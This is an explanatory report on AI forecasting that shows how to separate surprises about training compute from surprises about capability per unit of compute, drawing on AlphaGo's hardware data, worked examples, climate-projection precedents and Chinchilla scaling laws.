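# Separating surprise about compute investment from surprise about capability per unit of compute

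## Two reasons a model can be stronger than expected

People who forecast AI progress usually predict a result, such as a test score, a win against a human champion, or the year a system will manage some task. A new model can beat such a forecast for two broad reasons. Its developer may have used more computing power than the forecaster assumed, or the developer's methods and training data may have produced more capability per unit of computing power. Both reasons apply to many surprising models, and an outsider cannot tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

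### Compute and capability

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by running examples through it and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Each adjustment requires additions and multiplications. The total number of these operations over the final training run is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It can be roughly estimated from the number of chips, the speed of each and the running time. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, most notable results between 2012 and 2014 came from one to eight graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel), each rated at one or two trillion operations per second. Eight of the faster GPUs, running at full speed for a week, perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

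Training compute has grown so quickly that ratios are more useful than differences. OpenAI found that it rose about tenfold a year, and 300,000-fold (five and a half orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. Faster chips explained part of this growth, but more of it came from researchers who found ways to run more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Forecasting compute therefore largely means forecasting budgets.

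Capability is harder to measure. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41. A statistical procedure uses the results of models tested on several benchmarks to infer which benchmarks are harder, and a model rates higher for doing well on the hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, likens the procedure to item response theory, which examiners use to place test-takers and questions on a single scale.

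Epoch AI chose arbitrary units for the index, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum. It intends a ten-point jump to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature have gained 6 points a year. Because the index is built from benchmark scores, developers can make a model look more capable than it is by tuning it to do well on particular benchmarks.

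Researchers also use the loss, a measure closer to training. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text that its developer held back from training, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its recent models, all on the same internal set of texts.

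Loss tends to fall in a regular way as compute rises, and a scaling law is a curve fitted to that pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains three small models by the same recipe, using 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, and measures losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by a tenth. If the pattern holds, a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP should reach about 2.92, and the developer can predict this before training it. Real scaling laws are fitted to many more training runs and often also account for the number of parameters and the amount of data.

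### More from the same compute

Now let the developer change the recipe, with cleaner data, say, or a better design for the network, and let the new recipe reach a loss of 2.92 with only 10²⁰ FLOP. The old recipe needed ten times as much. That factor of ten is the compute-equivalent gain of the new recipe: the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the result of the new one. Multiplying it by the training compute gives the effective compute:

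effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

In the example, the new model has a training compute of 10²⁰ FLOP and an effective compute of 10²¹ FLOP. A second model, trained by the old recipe with 10²¹ FLOP, would have the same effective compute and the same loss. Someone who saw only the losses would think the models were equal, even though the second used ten times as much training compute.

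An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which calls this factor the "compute efficiency gain", illustrates it by comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. The essay uses the way MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's models to estimate that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of between about 30 and about 3,000, so it is much clearer that efficiency improved than by how much.

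The author suspects that most of these gains come from better data rather than clever algorithms. He also warns that the formula above treats the gain as one fixed number, although some methods help more at large amounts of compute than at small ones.

### AlphaGo and its hardware

The two sources of strength were hard to tell apart even before today's language models. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the Google laboratory DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described this as a feat that had been thought at least a decade away. In March 2016, just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, the Future of Life Institute republished a more measured essay, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, in which Miles Brundage asked how much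 of the jump would remain after accounting for hardware.

DeepMind's paper contained the data to answer this. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo on many hardware configurations, along with the two strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. They used the Elo scale, on which a side rated 230 points higher wins about 79 per cent of games. That gap is roughly one amateur rank, or dan.

| Program | CPUs (general-purpose processors) | GPUs | Elo rating |
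|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | none | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | none | 1929 |
| AlphaGo, smallest configuration | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo, standard single machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed, as described for the Fan Hui match | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| AlphaGo, largest distributed configuration | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

Brundage pointed out that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, the difference between a human amateur and a professional. DeepMind's headline comparison used the machine with eight GPUs. With one GPU, he noted, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. "Slightly" understates the gap a little, since the one-GPU version's 252-point lead over Crazy Stone is about one amateur dan, but the eight-GPU version led by 961 points.

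AlphaGo's largest configuration used far more hardware than any rival Brundage could find. None of those rivals ran on more than about 36 CPUs, and only one, Facebook's darkfmcts3, certainly used GPUs (64, with 8 CPUs). The best test would have been a match between darkfmcts3 and AlphaGo on equal hardware, but darkfmcts3 was offline by then. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably some improvement at equal hardware, but certainly a smaller one than comparing its largest configuration with those rivals suggested.

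The program used all of this hardware while choosing moves, so the table covers compute used in play, not training compute. Most of the gain from added hardware came early, a pattern Brundage did not dwell on. The second GPU added 557 points, whereas going from 8 GPUs to 280, with forty times as many CPUs, added only 278.

The same paper can also support an emphasis on method over hardware. Silver and colleagues held the machine fixed, at 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and removed parts of the program. The ratings ranged from 1,457, for a version that judged positions only by playing out fast simulated games, to 2,890 for the full program. Method therefore accounted for a span of 1,433 points, compared with 987 for hardware. These figures are not shares of one total, because each depends on what the other study held constant. The stripped-down version did not use the GPUs, so adding more would not have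 improved it. Extra hardware raised the program's rating as much as it did because DeepMind had built neural networks that could use it.

Brundage wrote that one could not conclude from AlphaGo's performance that its new networks were a major advance "without first adjusting for hardware, data, and effort". AlphaGo had learned from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 human games, by DeepMind's count, and he did not know what comparable programs had trained on. Its team had 15 to 20 people, several of them experts in computer Go, while Facebook's had one or two. He still thought the achievement impressive and lowered his estimate of its significance only a little. He objected to the idea of a single state of the art, since a program built by a large company with a cluster can set a record but may not improve on the best play available to a small team with a small computer.

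Eighteen months later, the same line of programs provided a contrasting case. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported that a new version running on four of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) had won 100 games out of 100 against the version that defeated Lee Sedol, which had used 48. They attributed AlphaGo's growing efficiency to better hardware at first and to algorithmic advances more recently. Chip counts from different generations are not exactly comparable, but the gain in strength plainly did not come from using more hardware during play. Yet AlphaGo Zero is also the endpoint of the 300,000-fold rise in training compute reported by OpenAI. It used little compute to play but a great deal to train, so any statement about its efficiency has to specify which compute it refers to.

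### What a forecaster needs to know

Part of the shock at AlphaGo came from forecasts that took no account of resources. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had said that such a victory was about a decade off. Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend of computer Go in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage reckoned was wrong by one year. But the trend came from small teams with modest machines, so anyone could have anticipated a jump above it once a rich company brought people, data and hardware to the problem. Brundage thought it far from obvious whether AlphaGo beat a trend adjusted for those inputs.

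Brundage later found the same problem in one of his own forecasts, even though it had come true. Early in 2017, when the record was about 150 per cent, he predicted that the best median score across some fifty Atari video games would be between 300 and 500 per cent by the end of the year. On this scale, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional game tester. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports that a system called Ape-X reached 434 per cent, but it used a great deal of computing power and game experience. The best result he knew of with resources like those of 2016 was 223 per cent, from a system called Rainbow. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari-playing AI whom Brundage consulted, judged that the forecast would have failed if compute had been held constant. A reader who knew only that the forecast was correct would have overestimated how much the learning methods had improved.

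The same score can therefore support different expectations. If a model reached it through more compute, someone who had known the compute in advance might have predicted it from the old scaling curve, and the natural question about the next model is whether anyone will pay for ten times as much compute. If the developer reached it through better methods or data, the old curve is out of date, and existing hardware can produce stronger models than before. Competitors may benefit too. Epoch AI's essay points out that when an innovation is easy to copy, other laboratories can catch up soon after the first without matching its spending on compute.

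Forecasters have been slow to build this into their work. Brundage's earlier paper *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) called for data linking the rate of progress to research effort, hardware and the availability of data. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) still found few efforts to model AI progress, and it called for models with several inputs, of the kind Brundage had proposed. Developers do not always separate the inputs either. OpenAI's loss improved steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute together, according to the Free Press Journal article *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Outsiders have to use other evidence to work out how much each contributed.

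When a model beats its forecast, how much of the error came from the amount of compute its developer used, and how much from the capability the developer got per unit of compute? Should the answer change what we expect of the next model?

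## Dividing a forecast error between compute and efficiency

Dividing a forecast error means working out how many points came from compute and how many from efficiency. That requires an equation linking both to the score, and the equation adds assumptions.

### The equation

The simplest version makes capability a straight line in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale:

y = a + b(log C + log E) + e

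Here y is the model's score on a capability index, C is its training compute in FLOP, and E is its efficiency, meaning the compute-equivalent gain of its methods and data over a reference method. E is 1 for the reference method. Logarithms are to base 10. The slope b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds, and a sets the overall level. The term e is measurement error from chance variation in testing, which changes the score without any change in capability.

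Efficiency can itself be divided into parts. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the rule that a language model's training compute is about six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. It then lets both quantities grow with the year of publication, as if newer methods made a model larger and its training text longer than they really are. In this version, log E is the sum of those two gains.

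The equation also treats a tenfold gain in efficiency as equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption. It uses a slope from Epoch AI's work of about 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. The paper adds that the assumption holds only if new methods help equally at every scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes that they do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as a useful simplification but acknowledges that progress may be faster at reducing the compute that existing capabilities need than at reaching new ones, a difference that a single number for efficiency cannot show.

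Compute has parts too:

log C = log(dollars spent) + log(FLOP per dollar)

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) split the historical growth of training compute along similar lines. In an invented example, a forecaster expected a developer to spend $100 million at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which buys 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer instead spent $500 million at 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar and used about 10^26.8 FLOP. Of the extra 0.8 orders of magnitude, 0.7 came from spending and 0.1 from cheaper computation, so only the 0.7 is a surprise about investment. Cheaper computation does not raise E either, because E measures capability per operation, regardless of price.

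If the slope is right and the score contains no measurement error, the forecast error is the sum of two terms:

compute surprise = b(log C − expected log C)

efficiency surprise = b(log E − expected log E)

Nobody observes E directly, so an analyst calculates the compute surprise from the developer's actual compute and treats the rest of the error as the efficiency surprise. The calculation uses the compute-conditional expectation, which is the score the forecaster would have predicted had they known the compute in advance. The efficiency surprise is the actual score minus this expectation.

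Forecasters in other fields use the same method. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* distinguishes an ex-ante forecast, which uses only what was known at the time, from an ex-post forecast, which uses the values that the predictors later took. Comparing them helps to separate errors in the predictors from errors in the forecasting model. The chapter adds that an ex-post forecast may use the actual predictors, but nobody should re-estimate the model on data from the forecast period. For an AI forecast, this means using the actual compute and leaving a, b and the expected efficiency as they stood on the forecast date. Refitting the curve with the surprising model included will pull the curve towards that model and make the efficiency surprise look smaller than it was.

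When efficiency is calculated as a remainder, it includes everything the analyst failed to measure, such as testing accidents and any error in the slope, along with real improvements in method. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this problem by comparing the remainder with the Solow residual in economics, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital leaves unexplained.

### A worked example

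All the numbers in this example are invented. Let scores on an index follow

y = 150 + 10[(log C − 25.5) + log E]

so that the reference method, at 10^25.5 FLOP, scores 150, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points. A forecaster expects log C to be 26.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and log E to be 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. In ordinary numbers, that is 10²⁶ FLOP used about 3.2 times as efficiently as under the reference method. The forecaster treats the two quantities as independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve), and there is no measurement error.

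The forecast is 150 + 10(0.5 + 0.5) = 160. The two quantities are independent, so their variances add to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The standard deviation is therefore 0.5 orders of magnitude, or 5 points.

The model scores 168, and its developer does not disclose the compute. The score implies that effective compute was 0.8 orders of magnitude higher than expected, but many combinations of compute and efficiency would produce that total. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate divides the error between them in proportion to their prior variances. Compute accounts for 0.09/0.25, or 36 per cent, of the error, which is 2.9 points. Efficiency accounts for the other 64 per cent, or 5.1 points, because the forecaster was less sure of it beforehand.

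This attribution is weak because learning the score reduces the standard deviation of log C only from 0.3 to 0.24. The 95 per cent range for the compute surprise runs from about −1.8 to +7.6 points, so the developer might have used less compute than expected.

A second forecaster is surer about efficiency than about compute, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for efficiency and 0.4 for compute. This forecaster also predicts 160, with the same standard deviation of 5, and sees the same 168, but attributes 5.1 points of the error to compute and 2.9 to efficiency. The score can't show which forecaster's division is right, because it determines only the total error, and each forecaster divides that total according to what they believed beforehand. Anyone who attributes a surprise before the developer discloses its compute should therefore state how uncertain they were about each input.

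Disclosure changes the picture, as two possible announcements show for the first forecaster:

| Training compute | Expected score at that compute | Compute surprise | Efficiency surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | 162.9 (best estimate) | +2.9 | +5.1 |
| 10^26.8 FLOP | 168 | +8 | 0 |
| 10^25.8 FLOP | 158 | −2 | +10 |

If the developer announces that it used 10^26.8 FLOP, it used 6.3 times as much compute as expected, with exactly the expected efficiency. If it announces 10^25.8 FLOP, it used less compute than expected, and its methods were ten times as efficient as the forecaster predicted. The two announcements would be about equally surprising, since each is roughly two standard deviations from the forecaster's estimate after seeing the score.

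Once the score is known, news about compute moves the estimate of efficiency in the opposite direction. The score fixes the sum of log C and log E, so every 0.1 added to the estimate of log C lowers the estimate of log E by 0.1. Before the release, the forecaster regarded the two as unrelated, so a leak about the size of the developer's data centre would not have changed their estimate of how efficient its methods were.

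The same trade-off appears in real data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation of this kind to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of capability is the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. They broke efficiency into progress shared across the field, an advantage particular to each developer, and a remainder particular to each model. They then compared the best-scoring models of the first and last periods in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by about 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the developer's advantage +0.3 and the model-specific remainder −1.3. (The parts differ slightly from the total because of rounding.)

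On these figures, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 looks inefficient for a model from OpenAI. But much of that apparent inefficiency could be an error in the compute estimate. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of parameters and training data, which they regard as substantially uncertain. If their figure of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model-specific remainder rises from −1.3 to −0.5, with the rest of the fitted equation held fixed.

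Measurement error is a third possible source of the surprise. If the invented index has a testing error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 8 points divide into 2.1 for compute, 3.8 for efficiency and 2.1 for testing error while compute remains undisclosed. If the developer then announces 10^25.8 FLOP, the remaining 10 points divide into 6.4 for efficiency and 3.6 for testing error, so more than a third of the apparent efficiency surprise is probably noise even after compute is fully disclosed.

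A forecaster who gave probabilities can also measure surprise by how improbable the outcome was. Writing c for log C, the chain rule of probability gives

−log p(c, y) = −log p(c) − log p(y|c)

The surprise at compute and score together is the surprise at the compute plus the surprise at the score given that compute. If surprise is measured in natural logarithms and set to zero at the most probable value, the 10^26.8 announcement gives 3.6 for compute and 0 for the score, and the 10^25.8 announcement gives 0.2 and 3.1. By this measure, the 8-point error from compute was more surprising than the 10-point error from efficiency, because the forecaster had been surer about compute.

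### When the slope may be wrong

The example took the slope as known, but in practice it is an estimate. A forecaster cannot tell a wrong slope from a change in efficiency using one new release, even when the developer discloses its compute, because one score cannot determine two unknowns. The model that scored 168 with 10^26.8 FLOP fits a slope of either 10 or 12 exactly. A slope of 10 implies a log E of 0.5, as expected, while a slope of 12 implies a log E of 0.2, which would make the model about half as efficient as the forecaster predicted.

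More models help if one developer trained them at several sizes with the same methods and data. E is then the same for all of them and drops out of the comparison, so differences in score reveal the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used this approach because compute has grown as methods have improved, which makes their effects hard to separate by comparing different models over time. The paper had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. On its original scale, where the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of about 0.46 units in the Llama 2 family but only about 0.28 in Llama 3.1.

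That gap greatly changes the efficiency estimate, from about a fourfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability with the Llama 2 slope to about a twentyfold fall with the Llama 3.1 slope. A flatter slope raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of the observed improvement, which leaves more to attribute to efficiency, and each unit of that remaining improvement converts into a larger factor of compute. The authors were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

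Much of this sensitivity comes from converting points to a compute factor. An efficiency effect of d points corresponds to a factor of 10^(d/b), so the slope b is in the exponent. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.79 in log-odds and an effect of 0.69 for shared progress between their first and last periods, which gives a factor of about 7.5. But their slope was 1.10 among the smaller models of major developers and 0.47 among the larger ones. With the effect held at 0.69, those slopes would give factors of about 4 and about 30. They found no statistically significant change in the slope over time, which is somewhat reassuring, but the difference between small and large models matters more to a forecaster extrapolating to the largest model yet.

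Even a long record of releases may not settle how to divide the error. Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 variants of their equation to some 230 language models. Their preferred version, which kept the slopes fixed and treated all progress as gains in efficiency, explained about 91 per cent of the variation in results held back from the fitting. Versions that allowed different or changing slopes typically explained between 88 and 91 per cent. A forecaster should therefore repeat the division with several plausible slopes and report how much the result changes.

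### When compute and efficiency interact

In the equation above, compute and efficiency contribute separately, so each adds the same number of points whether an analyst raises C or E to its actual value first. The order does matter when the value of a method depends on how much compute the developer applies it to.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, in which better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In the notation used here, and in arbitrary units,

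capability = min(E, C) × C

where min(E, C) is the smaller of the two. Suppose a forecaster expected both to be 10, and both turned out to be 100.

| | E = 10 | E = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 10 | 100 | 100 |
| C = 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The split of a forecast error between compute and efficiency can depend on which one the analyst changes first, even when the facts are the same. For example, capability might be a hundred times higher than expected. If the analyst changes compute first, capability rises tenfold, and efficiency then supplies another factor of ten, so they share the credit equally. If the analyst changes efficiency first, capability doesn't change, because there is too little compute to use the better methods. Compute then supplies the entire factor of a hundred.

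Shapley averaging, a technique from cooperative game theory, removes the dependence on order by giving each input its average contribution over all possible orders. On the logarithmic scale, compute contributes one order of magnitude when it comes first and two when it comes last, for an average of 1.5. Efficiency contributes nothing when it comes first and one order of magnitude when it comes last, for an average of 0.5. Compute therefore receives three quarters of the surprise and efficiency one quarter. With three inputs, there would be six orders to average.

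The result adds up to the whole error and favours neither input by its position, so it is a reasonable convention. But neither order is the true one, and no experiment could check the three quarters. The compute-conditional expectation uses a different convention, in which compute always comes first, so the part of the error that needs both inputs together is counted in the efficiency surprise. That order suits a forecaster who expects to learn the compute and then wants to know what else they got wrong.

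*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used Shapley values to divide the improvement from early image classifiers to newer ones among its sources, because its fitted equation was nonlinear and the shares could not easily be read off the coefficients. It attributed 30 to 55 per cent of the improvement to compute. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the same work, algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 per cent and larger datasets for 10 to 30 per cent.

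A Shapley share can also measure something other than what a forecaster wants to know. Mertens and colleagues used the method to explain the variation in scores among all 809 models in their data, and compute accounted for 32 per cent of it. In their equation, however, compute accounts for 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's performance. Many of the 809 models are small and broadly similar in size, so differences in method explain much of the variation in their scores, whereas the best model at the end of the period had nearly 5,000 times the compute of the best model at the start. The 32 per cent would therefore be a poor guide to how much of a forecast error about the next frontier model came from compute.

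### A precedent from climate science

Climate scientists have separated errors of this kind in published forecasts. A projection of global warming depends on forcing, which is how much greenhouse gases and other influences will alter the planet's energy balance, and on how much warming follows from each unit of forcing. McKitrick (2020), commenting on the study described below, notes that the emissions forecasts behind the forcing rest on social and economic assumptions and so lie outside the climate model. Forcing thus corresponds to compute, and warming per unit of forcing to capability per unit of compute.

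Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with later temperatures, both on warming over time and on warming relative to the change in forcing. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent on warming over time. Eight of the 17 had assumed forcings clearly stronger or weaker than those that occurred, and 14 were consistent on warming relative to forcing.

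The best-known case is James Hansen and colleagues' 1988 climate projection. Their Scenario B, which they considered perhaps the most plausible of three, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. It assumed that forcings would grow 27 per cent faster than the average estimate of their actual growth. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves roughly 21 per cent too much warming per unit of forcing, so on a logarithmic scale forcing accounts for a little over half of the error. The remaining error is within the uncertainty of the observations. Adjusting for the forcing error raises Scenario B's skill score from 0.48 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

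Adjusting for forcing made some projections look worse, and the average skill was 0.69 on both measures. Several models from the early 1970s had predicted temperatures well because two errors cancelled. They ignored the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which made warming per unit of forcing too high, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The skill of one of them, published by Mitchell in 1970, falls from 0.91 to 0.41 after the adjustment. Errors can also cancel in an AI forecast. If the model in the worked example had scored exactly 160 with 10^26.8 FLOP, the forecast would have shown no overall error, even though it was wrong by +8 points on compute and −8 on efficiency.

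The climate case is easier in two respects. Hausfather and colleagues had independent estimates of the forcing, with an ensemble of 1,000 versions to represent its uncertainty, whereas AI developers often keep their compute secret. The climate researchers could also treat warming per unit of forcing as roughly constant over the decades they studied. AI efficiency changes from year to year, so a forecaster has to predict it as well as the slope.

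Even with these advantages, the adjustment failed when the actual forcing was too far from the assumed forcing. Hansen's Scenario C used the same climate model as Scenario B but assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000. The adjustment reduced Scenario C's skill from 0.66 to 0.28 because it assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing, but temperatures respond with a delay. A compute-conditional expectation can fail in a similar way when a developer's compute is far outside the range the forecaster used to fit the curve.

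## What scaling laws lead one to expect at a given amount of compute

To build a compute-conditional expectation, a forecaster fits a curve to earlier models, enters the new model's actual training compute, and adds the improvement in methods they had expected by its release date. Most scaling laws predict loss, so the forecaster also needs a second relationship that converts loss into a benchmark score. Researchers have been more successful at predicting loss than at converting it into benchmark scores.

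### From compute to loss

The best-known law takes its name from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained to test it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with the formula

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five quantities are constants estimated from the training runs. L₀ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word of a text is never fully predictable. (Hoffmann and colleagues call it E, but this report uses E for efficiency.) The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with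 a fixed amount of compute can enlarge the model only by training it on less text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from 240 of the original runs, whose losses they recovered from the colours of a published chart. They obtained L₀ = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.081 and the third is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.974. The table gives the same calculation for four model sizes.

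| Parameters and tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion, 300 billion (Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 8 billion, 15 trillion (the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.022 |
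| 405 billion, 15.6 trillion (the size of Llama 3.1 405B) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.044 | 0.031 | 1.893 |

The last two rows show the losses that DeepMind's 2022 methods and data would have achieved at those sizes, which is the kind of expectation a scaling law provides. They are not estimates of the losses of Meta's models.

The models in the first three rows used similar amounts of compute but have different predicted losses, because their developers divided the compute differently between parameters and text. The 8-billion-parameter model used the most compute of the three and has the worst predicted loss. Developers train small models on this much text because small models are cheaper to run. According to the formula, a model with the best balance of parameters and text would reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of what the 8-billion-parameter model used. An analyst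 who looked only at total compute would mistake a decision to save on running costs for poor methods.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relates compute to the length of task that models could complete, comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It replaces each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have given the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. With this adjustment, a single slope accounts for 95 per cent of the variation within families, up from 91 per cent without it.

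The 405-billion-parameter model was trained with about 65 times as much compute as Chinchilla, yet its predicted loss is only 0.081 lower. Under this law, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above L₀, so the absolute gains shrink as the loss approaches L₀. A small error in loss can therefore correspond to a large error in compute. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, lowering the loss by another 0.01 would take more than twice as much compute.

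The constants are also hard to estimate. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally obtained, the formula predicts a loss of 1.812 for the largest model in the table, which is 0.081 lower than the corrected constants give. Under the corrected law, no amount of compute would reach 1.812, because the loss cannot fall below 1.817. The two versions differ by only 0.053 for Chinchilla, which is much closer in size to the models used for the fit.

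Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the software searching for the best constants, which had stopped too early. The same mistake made the original confidence intervals far too narrow. Intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), researchers still commonly start a search from every point on a grid of possible constants (4,500 points for this formula) and keep the fit with the lowest error. A forecaster who keeps only that fit will not see whether other fits were nearly as good but gave different predictions for larger models.

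### Forecasts made before training

Developers have used such laws to predict the loss of their own models. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, in which loss is a power of compute plus a constant, to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on a set of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

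OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It used the average of −log(pass rate) rather than the share of problems solved, where the pass rate is the fraction of attempts at a problem that succeed. This average improves clearly when a model goes from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, while an ordinary score hardly changes. OpenAI found that the average fell roughly as a power law in compute.

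OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method only works where small models succeed at least occasionally, so it cannot predict that a large model will solve a problem that no smaller model ever solved.

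The report also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which OpenAI's earlier models had become less accurate as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed that decline, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have wrongly predicted a further drop in accuracy.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's forecast for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta first trained small models using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and chose the best-balanced size at each level of compute. It then fitted a straight line between the logarithm of compute and the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, a more specific measure than the loss on general text. It used this line to predict the large model's loss.

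The second step converted that loss into accuracy using an S-shaped curve. Accuracy is close to chance when the loss is high, rises quickly as the loss falls through a middle range, and levels off near a perfect score. The small models covered only part of this curve, so Meta added its older and larger Llama 2 models. This assumes a given loss on the answers corresponds to the same accuracy in both generations, even though Meta had changed the training data and how it divided text into tokens.

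The paper's example is ARC Challenge, a set of school-level science questions, on which the forecast only slightly underestimated the large model. This was a long extrapolation, to 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. However, ARC Challenge was not a very demanding test of the method. The finished Llama 3 models scored from 83 per cent for the smallest to 97 per cent for the largest, so the large model was on the flat upper part of the curve, where even a substantial error in the predicted loss changes the accuracy very little.

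### Where the second step fails

These successes concern a few benchmarks that the developers selected. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and found that performance on only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance worsened, rose and fell, fluctuated too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed low before rising suddenly.

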